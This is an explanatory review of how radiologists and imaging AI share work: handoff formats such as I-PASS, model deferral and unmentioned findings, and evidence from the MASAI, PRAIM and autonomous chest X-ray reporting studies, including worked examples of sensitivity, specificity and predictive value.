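# Human-AI collaboration in medical imaging: handoffs between model and reader, responsibility, and clinical safety

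## How images are read with AI, and what a clinical handoff is

Human-AI collaboration in medical imaging means that clinicians and software share the work of interpreting X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and other images. The software is now mostly machine-learning models trained on large archives of earlier images, and its share of the work varies widely. Some products only move urgent scans up a queue, while others outline a suspicious spot or draft the report. The reader is the clinician, usually a radiologist, who interprets the image and is responsible for the report. A finding is one thing an image may show, such as fluid around a lung (a pleural effusion) or a small round shadow in the lung (a nodule).

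*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, points out that the errors of readers and models overlap only in part, so each can in principle make up for the other's misses. Readers overlook things when they are tired or distracted, whereas models tend to fail on images unlike their training data or when they lack clinical context. The review adds that the roles have to be clear, because a badly specified division of work can undermine this advantage. A reader who believes the model has checked for a collapsed lung, when the model has no output for that finding, may do worse than a reader working alone. The benefit therefore depends heavily on what information passes from model to reader and in what form. Hospitals have long faced a similar problem when one clinician takes over a patient from another.

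### One radiograph, from order to signature

For example, a patient of about seventy arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The physician orders a chest radiograph and notes on the request that the patient has heart failure and a fever. A radiographer positions the patient and takes the image, which goes to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS) and joins the worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their cases. A radiologist opens the image, compares it with earlier films, dictates a description and a conclusion, corrects the text and signs the report. The report then goes back to the physician.

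Software can be used at nearly every step of radiology. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) sorts the published applications into nine stages, from choosing the examination to follow-up, and includes billing. Research is concentrated in image analysis and reporting. The paper is also a narrative review, so it describes the field but does not measure effects, and much of the research it covers is retrospective and comes from single hospitals.

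Image processing is the earliest point at which software can change what the reader sees. Models remove noise from low-dose images or rebuild a picture from less data. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues warn that smoothing may also weaken faint lesions, and that studies deal with this risk inconsistently. If a lesion disappears at this step, neither the reader nor any later model can find it.

A triage model then screens each incoming image for a few urgent findings and moves suspected cases up the worklist. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a simulation in which the average turnaround for chest radiographs showing a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) fell from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, and another in which the average delay for critical chest findings fell from 11.2 days to 2.7. These different timescales suggest that the gain depends heavily on how long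 the queue was to begin with. The gain was smaller in a real deployment on CT scans that showed clots in the lung arteries, where the mean turnaround fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. A patient whose pneumothorax the model misses can end up behind everyone it flagged, and the pneumothorax simulation found that the longest turnaround could increase unless the system had safeguards. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues found no prospective randomized evaluation of such prioritization across several sites.

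During the reading, software can mark a region with a box or a colored overlay, or give a score, such as 0.82 for pleural effusion. That score can be read as an 82% chance of effusion only if someone has checked that such scores match how often effusion is present, and the manufacturer or the hospital must set a threshold to turn it into a yes or no. Software can also draft text for the reader to edit. The language models in Chendeb El Rai and colleagues' review, up to GPT-4, wrote fluently, but their diagnostic conclusions were worse than radiologists'. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so that comparison is probably out of date. After the reader has finished, software can compare the dictated report with the model's own detections and raise an alert only where the two disagree.

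The US Food and Drug Administration sorts much of this software into device types by intended use. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks places on an image that may be abnormal and leaves the reader to judge what they are. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) characterizes an abnormality, for instance by estimating how likely a breast lesion is to be malignant. Computer-aided triage (CADt) alerts clinicians to a possibly urgent examination without marking a location on the image.

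The type of product determines what the reader can conclude from a missing mark or alert. A triage product for bleeding in the brain does not check for tumors or fractures, because they are outside its scope, the list of findings that the manufacturer built it to assess and obtained clearance for. If it raises no alert, the scan could still show a tumor or fracture and still needs an ordinary reading.

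### Counting hits and misses

Suppose 100 patients have a chest radiograph and 10 of them have a pleural effusion. A model flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 patients without one. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the finding whom it flags, is 8 in 10, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the finding whom it does not flag, is 81 in 90, or 90%.

A reader looking at an unflagged image needs to know how far to trust the absence of a flag, which is measured by the negative predictive value. The model left 83 patients unflagged, and 81 of them have no effusion, so its negative predictive value is about 98%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 90 of the 100 patients have no effusion and a model that never flagged anyone would reach 90%. The value also depends on how common effusions are. On a ward where 50 of 100 patients have one, a model with the same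 sensitivity and specificity would miss 10 effusions among 55 unflagged patients, and the negative predictive value would drop to 82%. The same model's claim that a finding is absent is therefore more reliable in a screening clinic than on a ward full of sick people.

In screening, recall means calling a person back for more tests. A clinic that examines 100 women and calls 4 of them back has a recall rate of 4%. Machine-learning papers use the same word for sensitivity. In double reading, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third reader or a joint discussion settles their disagreements. Suppose both readers clear 93 of the 100 women, both want to recall 2, and they disagree about the other 5. If the third reader decides to recall 2 of those 5, the clinic recalls 4 women in total.

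### What an output can do with a finding

The radiograph of the breathless patient shows a hazy white patch at the base of the right lung. The broad term for this is lung opacity, an area that looks whiter than normal lung because something denser than air is blocking more of the beam. Its subtypes include edema, consolidation and infiltration. Edema is fluid that has seeped into the lung, often because the heart is failing. Consolidation means that fluid, pus or blood has filled the air spaces, as in pneumonia. Infiltration is an older, vaguer term for ill-defined density in the lung tissue. The request form lists both heart failure and a fever, so the difference between edema and consolidation matters, because edema points toward diuretics and consolidation toward antibiotics.

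An image that shows any of the three subtypes, such as consolidation, also shows a lung opacity, so an image with no lung opacity shows none of them. But an opacity alone does not show which subtype is present, and it may be none of them, because a collapsed segment of lung or a tumor also appears white.

For any one of these findings, a model's output can do one of four things:

1. It can assert that the finding is present: "consolidation, right lower zone."
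2. It can assert that the finding is absent, which is an exclusion: "no consolidation."
3. It can defer, which leaves the decision on consolidation to the reader and makes that plain.
4. It can leave consolidation unmentioned.

The fourth is the troublesome one because it has four possible causes that all look the same on the screen. Consolidation may be absent, the model may have scored it just below the threshold, the manufacturer may never have included it in the model's scope, or the model may have left it to the reader without any sign that it did so.

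An output for this patient might combine these states by asserting lung opacity, excluding edema, deferring consolidation and not mentioning infiltration. The reader then knows that there is an opacity, can accept or dispute the claim about edema, has to decide about consolidation, and can only guess about infiltration. Not every combination makes sense. Rules of formal coherence determine, for example, whether a model that has deferred lung opacity may still exclude consolidation.

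Deferral has to be part of a model's design. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), the basic network has two outputs for each of 14 findings, one for the finding and one for deferring it, so it can assert, exclude or defer any of them. Its images come from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest radiographs from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. The network has no output for free air under the diaphragm, a surgical emergency that a chest radiograph can show, so the absence of a warning from it is not evidence that there is no free air.

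Researchers who grade machine-written reports have begun to count missing findings separately from incorrect ones. The CLARITY criteria in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) cover 12 categories, including lung opacity, and grade each as correct, incorrect or missing. A second label records whether the error is relevant, so that a trivial omission does not count heavily against an otherwise useful report. This is a sensible way to grade reports, but it does little to help a reader in the middle of a case, because an evaluator can call a finding missing only by knowing what the report should have contained, and the reader is still working that out.

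### Handoffs between clinicians

A handoff is the transfer of information and responsibility for patients between healthcare professionals, a definition that *Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)* attributes to the World Health Organization. Information can be passed on without making responsibility clear. For example, a night doctor may tell the day doctor everything about a patient but leave it unclear who will follow up on an outstanding blood test, so each assumes the other is doing it. Good practice therefore has the receiver repeat the main points and confirm what they are now responsible for. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, required a standardized approach to handoff communication, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014).

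The best-known handoff format is I-PASS, named after the initials of its five parts. The sender states how sick the patient is (illness severity), sums up the case (patient summary), lists what still has to be done (action list) and explains what might go wrong and how to respond (situation awareness and contingency plans). The receiver then repeats the main points back (synthesis by the receiver). *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of a program built around I-PASS in nine pediatric residency programs in the United States and Canada from 2011 through 2013. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 per 100 admissions before the program to 18.8 after it. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm that better care would have averted, fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Residents included more of the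 prescribed elements in both written and spoken handoffs, and the spoken ones took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4).

It is unclear how much of this the format caused. The before-and-after comparison had no parallel control group, and The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, noted in its summary that such a design cannot establish cause. The rate of unpreventable adverse events hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions), which somewhat supports a causal effect, because a change in how sick the patients were, or in how hard the researchers looked for harm, would probably have changed that rate too. But other safety work at the same hospitals could still have contributed, and three of the nine sites showed no significant reduction in errors. The intervention also included more than the mnemonic. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Handoff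 program can reduce medical errors 23%, study finds*, the program included communication training, observation by faculty and a campaign to keep the practice going, so a hospital that adopted only the mnemonic could not count on the same result.

Later work suggests that better handoff documents do not always lead to measurably better outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine quality elements had improved notably 18 months after the intervention, but readmissions at 30 and 90 days did not differ significantly. Readmission is a cruder measure than the errors Starmer and colleagues counted, so the studies do not contradict each other.

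SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) is an older and shorter format. For the patient above, the situation is breathlessness with a new opacity at the right base, the background is heart failure and a fever, the assessment is that pneumonia seems more likely than edema, and the recommendation is to start treatment and repeat the film. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover*, explain that the fixed structure of such formats spares the sender from having to recall, under pressure and with interruptions, what a colleague will need. They also draw on a survey of handover techniques that contrasts SBAR, which includes an interpretation of the patient's condition, with air traffic control checklists, which list discrete facts such as the runway in use and leave the receiving controller to work out what they imply. A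 list of findings with scores resembles the air traffic control checklists, and it works if the list is complete and the receiver knows what each item covers.

### Handoffs from software

The usual output of an imaging model contains little information compared with an I-PASS handoff. The comparison below uses an image-only model that reports scores or marks on the chest radiograph. Products differ, and some also take in clinical text.

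| I-PASS element | What the model's output usually contains | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | An urgency flag or a score, for findings in scope | Severity of everything else |
| Patient summary | Nothing beyond the image | Heart failure, fever, earlier films |
| Action list | Rarely any list of open findings | Which findings still need a decision |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | Seldom a reason for a low score or a deferral | What to check if the likeliest answer proves wrong |
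| Synthesis by the receiver | No step for it | Any record that the reader took up a deferred finding |

A model's output also needs to state its scope and the source of each assertion. I-PASS has no letter for either, because clinicians can normally take them for granted with a colleague. The receiver has a fair idea, for example, what a second-year resident examines and how. Without these statements, the reader of a model's output lacks that background.

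Responsibility is the hardest part of a clinical handoff to carry over to AI. A model has no responsibility to give up, unlike a night doctor handing over a patient. Its deferral can transfer the task of deciding, but only if the reader notices; who is legally responsible if nobody decides is a separate matter. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat handover as one of the ways human oversight reduces harm, with people taking over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. They add that a safe transfer requires the person taking over to have enough awareness of the situation, and they warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A reader answerable for a finding that the software silently dropped is in much the same position. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) calls for systems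 designed so that a model's abstention triggers a defined handover to clinicians.

Several designs from 2026 try to add what is missing from the handoff, but none has yet been shown to help the receiving clinician read images better.

Bishop and colleagues combine two incomplete records of a task handoff: the computer log and the worker's note. The log records exactly when things happened but omits what people said, which the note covers, though with memory errors. Their software turns both records into small typed facts, such as where a patient is and what that patient still needs. It then matches the facts, labels each one as confirmed by both sources, present in only one, or in conflict, and removes any that later events have made outdated. A language model writes the report only after these steps. In a test, 13 students played a ten-minute computer game in which they ran errands for five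 patients on a hospital-like floor, with a memory task as an interruption, and then wrote a note for a successor. The researchers scored each report by how much searching it would save the successor and how much effort its false statements would waste.

The students' own notes would have saved a median of 159 units of effort, and the reports from the full software 549. Giving the log and the note directly to the same language model saved about as much effort as the full software but wasted far more, a median of 180 units against 46. A newer reasoning model, GPT-5.6-terra, did at least as well as the full software when given both sources in a single prompt, so the intermediate steps seem to make up for a weaker model. They still provide a record that someone can audit, but the system's labels for source and conflict do not appear in the final text. Nobody took over the game in the test, and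 none of the participants were clinicians.

*StrokeGuard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows the hospital where each finding came from. It guides an untrained relative through a stroke check of face, arms and speech before the ambulance arrives, using video where possible. If recording the patient's speech keeps failing, the relative may describe the speech in words, for that step only. The report to the hospital gives each result with the type of evidence behind it, the reason for any fallback and a history of how the result was produced. A doctor can see, for example, that the finding of arm weakness comes from video and that of slurred speech from a relative's description. Text can never overwrite a completed video result. Each step has its own slot, which is marked pending until evidence arrives, so an unfinished speech check does not look like a normal result.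 In the same way, a chest radiograph report with a slot for every finding in scope would remove much of the ambiguity of unmentioned findings.

The evidence for StrokeGuard covers only the sender's side of the handoff, because no hospital doctor received the reports. Twelve lay participants, in two groups, assessed an actor using either the system or a paper form. Those using the system rated the experience higher, at 56.3 against 45.5 on the researchers' own nine-question scale, and finished in an average of 81 seconds, compared with 116 for the paper form.

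Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, propose linking statements in a report to the measurement, image region or earlier examination that supports them. A consistency checker would look for missing required fields and for contradictions between the description and the conclusion, and a log would keep the reader's edits. Both authors work for a company, Xylemed, and they describe an architecture but report no clinical results. They acknowledge that a link can point to a nodule's location on the image, but that "no pneumothorax" often has no such location. They suggest supporting such statements with template defaults, workflow rules and the reader's review. However, a default can state that a finding is absent when neither the model nor the reader has assessed it. The reader's signature is the closest thing in their design to an acknowledgement by the receiver,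 and it covers the whole report at once, including the defaults.

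## Dividing the work by case

In case-level allocation, a rule assigns each whole examination to the model alone, to one reader, or to several readers. In assistance, the model and the reader both examine every image, and the reader considers the model's marks or scores before deciding. Programs often do both. For example, the score used to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram may also appear on their screens while they read it, which makes it hard to tell which use of the software produced a result.

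### The argument for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argue in an editorial in the journal *Radiology* that the model and the radiologist should have separate jobs. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a news article from the society that publishes the journal, describes the three arrangements they propose:

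- **AI first.** The model does the opening part of the work, such as gathering the relevant history from the electronic record, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- **Doctor first.** The radiologist reads the images, and the software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** A sorting step sends some cases to the AI alone, some to a radiologist alone, and the rest to both.

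Their main reason is that AI assistance often helps less than expected. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today, a trade magazine, that radiologists who see a model's suggestions sometimes follow them too readily (automation bias) and sometimes discount them when they are right (automation neglect). If either the model or the radiologist decides a case alone, neither error can occur.

Separation works fully only for cases that one party handles alone. In the AI-first arrangement the radiologist still relies on what the model prepared, and a summary that leaves out an earlier cancer can mislead as badly as a wrong mark on the image. Another drawback of separation is that when only one party examines a case, the other can't correct its mistakes. Rajpurkar and Topol's argument therefore holds only if, for the cases in question, bad interaction does more harm than a second look does good. That is most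 plausible where the model is almost never wrong, as it may be with plainly normal images.

Rajpurkar and Topol do not claim to have shown this. Topol told RSNA that it is "still early for getting a definitive assessment," and they call for pilot programs to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. Their examples are also proposals. In one, a trauma center would have AI go first on overnight chest films and the doctor go first when teaching residents. Rajpurkar says general AI systems cannot yet do the work of a senior resident.

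### MASAI: a score sets the number of readers

Double reading is standard in European breast screening and takes a great deal of radiologists' time. Researchers in southwest Sweden ran the MASAI trial to test whether they could use a risk score to decide which mammograms need a second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

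In the AI arm, a program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The readers could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas, but were instructed to do so only at the end of their own reading. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the software produced no score, the examination went to ordinary double reading.

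| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False-positive recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI arm found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never harm the patient, so finding more of them can mean more unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, where this worry is greatest.

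Finding more cancers at screening is a benefit only if fewer are diagnosed later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that the upper end of the interval must be below 1.20, so the result narrowly passed. The trial gives good evidence that dropping most second readings did not raise interval cancers by as much as a fifth. It does not establish that they fell, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, also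 describes the 12% reduction as nonsignificant.

Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both arms. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates above correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI arm and 93 in the other arm, a difference of about 11, whereas screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from additional detections. Some of those will be cancers that the next screening round would have caught at a later stage, and some may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Results from the next round should help distinguish these two groups.

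MASAI tested triage and assistance together, although it is often cited as evidence for triage. Removing second readers can hardly increase cancer detection by itself, so the extra detections presumably came from the scores and marks, which are assistance, and the saved readings from triage. If so, the best randomized evidence in this area fits poorly with Rajpurkar and Topol's pessimism about assistance. The trial also provides little evidence about leaving cases to the model alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

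Other programs have used the model as a reader. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists could not see the AI's results, and a high enough AI score sent an examination to the consensus discussion even if both readers had cleared it. This keeps the judgments independent, which is close to the aim of role separation. In the same study, AI plus one radiologist found about 4% more cancers than ordinary double reading, with 4% fewer recalls. In a UK trial that Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) cite in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, replacing the second reader with AI gave equivalent performance and reduced human reading by 46%. These gains in detection are smaller than MASAI's, but the studies used different software and populations, so comparing them cannot show whether readers should see the score.

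MASAI's result also comes from one screening region, one make of mammography machine and one version of the software. A retrospective Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, compared version 1.7, the one used in MASAI, with version 2.1. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would therefore cut the share of these cancers that go to a single reader from about 13% to about 6.5%. This update would be an improvement, but another could make things worse even if the hospital kept the same rule.

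### PRAIM: normal, alert or no call

The software in Germany's PRAIM study identifies which examinations the model rates as clear-cut, which a score from 1 to 10 does not do. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data from 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites. The 119 radiologists could read the examinations in a viewer made by the company Vara or in their usual software.

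Vara's viewer sorts examinations into three groups. One model, tuned for high sensitivity, picks out those that look clearly unsuspicious, and each of these carries a "normal" tag in the worklist before anyone opens it. Another model, tuned for high specificity, picks out the most suspicious examinations but at first shows the radiologist nothing. If the radiologist then clears the images, the "safety net" appears, with an alert and a marked region, and the radiologist has to accept or reject it. On everything else the software makes no call. The developers set the thresholds on older German data, aiming for about 60% normal tags and 1.5% safety-net alerts, which leaves about two-fifths of examinations entirely to the readers. (Fixed thresholds are the simplest way to decide what to leave to a reader, and a system can also learn that choice from examples.)

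In handoff terms, the normal tag is an exclusion that covers the whole examination, and the safety net is an assertion that the software withholds until the reader disagrees with it. A "no call" result is a deferral. The viewer does not label deferrals, but readers can infer them because their training covered the tags and alerts. A missing tag means that the model has not excluded cancer, but the reader cannot tell whether an alert is waiting, which protects the first reading from the model's influence. If the reader clears the images and no alert appears, the model had no strong suspicion either. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same is true of nearly all examinations.

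The AI group consisted of examinations for which at least one of the two readers used Vara's viewer. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in that group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. The safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of those cases, and 204 of these 1,077 women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other reader might have caught some. The software tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them.

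PRAIM's weak point is how examinations were divided between the two groups. In MASAI, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which arm they would read. In PRAIM, they chose the viewer for each examination, and some read the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first lacked a synchronized zoom and because consensus meetings went more smoothly when everyone had used the same program. This left the control group with a disproportionate share of suspicious examinations, and Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis plan.

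Their new analysis gives most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read in either viewer, given the pair of readers and whether the software had tagged the examination normal. In the raw counts, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000, against 6.0 in the control group, and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, against 38.4. After weighting, the AI group had slightly fewer recalls than the control group.

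Weighting can correct only for the variables it includes. If radiologists also chose their viewer by how difficult an untagged mammogram looked, the groups would still differ. Eisemann and colleagues tested for leftover bias with a placebo comparison, in which no effect should appear, and found a difference of 0.8%. That small difference is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias more than half the size of the main result remains possible. The paper also has no interval-cancer results, so it cannot show how many cancers the normal tag and the radiologists both missed.

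Radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination with a normal tag and 30 seconds on one with no call. Readers in the control group found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had classed as normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The counts are small, and the gap could be due to the readers' choice of viewer or to quicker, less careful reading of images already tagged normal.

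Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and 57% of the reading would have been eliminated. The calculation assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining examinations exactly as they did, which is less certain than it seems.

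### Chest radiographs that no radiologist reads

Autonomous reporting puts that scenario into practice. The software classifies a chest radiograph as normal and issues the report without a radiologist looking at the image. The appeal is obvious in a country such as the UK, which has a 30% shortfall of radiologists and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026).

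Developers first have to decide what counts as normal, and there is no agreed definition. A healed rib fracture, for example, is an abnormality but rarely changes what a doctor does. Some researchers count only films with no abnormality as normal, while others use a broader category of "unremarkable" films, which may show minor findings. The broader category lets the software clear more films, but a referring doctor who receives an automatic report needs to know which category the software uses.

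Developers then set the threshold. Because missing disease is worse than raising a false alarm, they choose a very high sensitivity, find the score that achieves it on films with known answers, and accept the resulting specificity. Plesner, Müller and colleagues did this in a 2023 retrospective study of 1,529 patients, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. The software flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal films (99.1%) and 616 of 617 with critical abnormalities. The radiologists' original reports had caught 72.3% of the abnormal films and 93.5% of the critical ones. But the software could clear only 120 of the 429 normal films, or 7.8% of all the films in the study. It would also have cleared the 10 abnormal films it missed, so one in 13 of its automatic normal reports would have been wrong. Only one of those errors involved a critical abnormality.

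In a 2024 study, Plesner and colleagues used the broader category and tested three thresholds. According to Physician's Weekly, 62.8% of the films were remarkable. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* gives the share of unremarkable films that the software identified at each threshold. The table applies these figures to 1,000 films, 628 remarkable and 372 unremarkable.

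| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films cleared by mistake | Share of cleared films that are unremarkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 91 | 0.6 | 99.3% |
| 99.0% | 175 | 6 | 96.5% |
| 98.0% | 196 | 13 | 94.0% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% lets the software clear 84 more unremarkable films but adds about 6 mistakes. Lowering it further to 98.0% adds another 6 mistakes and clears only 21 more films, which seems too small a gain for the added errors. Yet only the 98.0% threshold matches Plesner's estimate, in an RSNA press release, that software could report more than 20% of all chest X-rays.

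The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. When Plesner and colleagues set the software to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, 87.2%, it missed critical findings in 2.2% of remarkable films, while the radiologists missed them in 1.1%. Plesner told HCPLive that radiologists take the clinical situation into account and the AI does not. He concludes that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist just to maintain the standard of care. In this study, its rate of critical misses fell to the radiologists' level at a sensitivity of about 95%.

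Both studies used films that radiologists had already reported, so no patient was sent home because of an automatic report. Plesner wanted a prospective trial of one of the thresholds before widespread use. Nash and colleagues cite a prospective study from 2024 alongside Plesner's first study and give a range of 28% to 67% for specificity at sensitivities above 99%. The lower figure is Plesner's, so the higher one presumably comes from the prospective study. One hospital could therefore save more than twice as much work as another, depending on the software, the patients and the definition of normal. There is even less evidence about patients' health. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies across several kinds of imaging and found that efficiency gains were concentrated in normal examinations,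 but none of the studies measured patient outcomes.

The law on autonomous reporting differs from place to place. The company Oxipit obtained the first European CE mark, in risk class IIb, for software that autonomously reports chest radiographs with no abnormality. A CE mark allows a manufacturer to market a device in the European Union. According to Nash and colleagues, autonomous reporting is currently illegal in the UK because the regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign the report. The regulations also treat a report as a clinical evaluation, which goes beyond a description of the image. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the radiograph is normal, and software that analyses only the image cannot identify that need. British data protection law may also entitle patients to refuse a purely automated decision, and nobody has settled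 who is responsible for an error. Nash and colleagues still think that such software could help in the short term if the law changes and hospitals monitor it closely.

### The same software in a sicker population

A department that buys this software will not have Plesner's mix of patients, so the negative predictive value there will differ even at the same sensitivity and specificity. With *Se* for sensitivity, *Sp* for specificity and *p* for the proportion of films that show something remarkable, it is

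NPV = *Sp* × (1 − *p*) / [*Sp* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *Se*) × *p*]

The numerator is the share of all films that the software clears correctly, and the denominator adds the share it clears by mistake. This example applies the middle threshold above, with a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 47.1%, to 1,000 films in four settings. Only the 62.8% comes from the study.

| Remarkable films | Cleared correctly | Cleared by mistake | NPV | Mistakes among cleared films |
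|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 447 | 0.5 | 99.9% | 1 in about 900 |
| 20% | 377 | 2 | 99.5% | 1 in about 190 |
| 62.8% | 175 | 6 | 96.5% | 1 in 29 |
| 90% | 47 | 9 | 84.0% | 1 in 6 |

As disease becomes more common, a model that automatically reports normal films has fewer of them to clear and may miss more abnormal ones. Its normal reports might almost always be right at health checks, but would be wrong one time in six on a ward where nine in ten films are abnormal.

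The ward could switch to the strictest threshold, which has a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 24.5%. This would raise the negative predictive value back to 96.5%, but the software would then clear only about 25 films in 1,000, hardly enough to justify buying it. Autonomous reporting is therefore safest and saves the most work where most people are well.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity will vary between patient groups. Very sick patients may have disease that is easier to detect, but their films may also be poorer because they are taken in bed, with tubes and wires across the chest. A hospital therefore has to measure both rates on its own patients before it relies on any row of the table.

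### What is left for the reader

If the software takes the easy cases, radiologists are left with mostly difficult films, which Nash and colleagues worry will be more tiring to read and lead to more errors. They also worry about calibration, because radiologists stay confident in calling a film normal by seeing many normal films. The risk is greater for trainees, who have not yet learned to recognize a normal film. Beger and colleagues raise the same concern about training but consider it an open question whether the concern will prove right for a whole specialty.

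There is experimental evidence that the mix of cases affects judgment. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without being told the proportion. When the same mammograms were first read in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, sensitivity was 61% and specificity was 98%. In the experiment, sensitivity was 81% and specificity was 67%. The researchers think that the radiologists gradually noticed how much cancer there was and unintentionally became readier to call an image suspicious.

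When the radiologists reread the mammograms six weeks later with AI support, sensitivity fell to 75% and specificity rose to 86%. They found 16 cancers they had missed before, but missed 39 they had previously found. The manufacturer's software ran at a threshold chosen to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and its use shifted their readings back toward that standard.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of triage. The radiologists were not the original readers, had no earlier images for comparison, and knew that their readings would not cause any woman to be recalled. Half of their cases were cancers, a far higher share than any screening filter would produce. In PRAIM, removing every examination tagged normal would have raised the rate of screen-detected cancer on the remaining list from 6.2 to about 14 per 1,000. With Plesner's loosest threshold, the share of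 remarkable chest films would rise from 63% to 78%. Nobody knows how far readers would shift in response to changes of that size.

Such a shift can be appropriate, because a doubtful shadow deserves more suspicion when cancer is more likely. The MASAI researchers showed readers the risk scores partly for this reason. They hoped for a "beneficial bias," with fewer false alarms among low-risk women and fewer misses among high-risk ones. False positives hardly rose in the trial. Readers also did not simply follow the scores. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. But they still read the low-risk mammograms, so the trial did not test what happens when those are removed from the reading list. The shift is more dangerous when a reader's sense of how common disease is no longer matches the list, for instance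 after a software update or when a radiologist works at one hospital that filters its images and another that does not.

Nash and colleagues suggest putting a random selection of the cleared films back on radiologists' lists and giving others to trainees to report. This would keep normal films in view and provide an audit, which autonomous reporting otherwise lacks because no one else reads the films. It would take only a little of the saved time. If a department with Plesner's patients and loosest threshold returned a tenth of its cleared films, radiologists would reread about 21 of every 1,000 films and could expect to find about one mistake among them.

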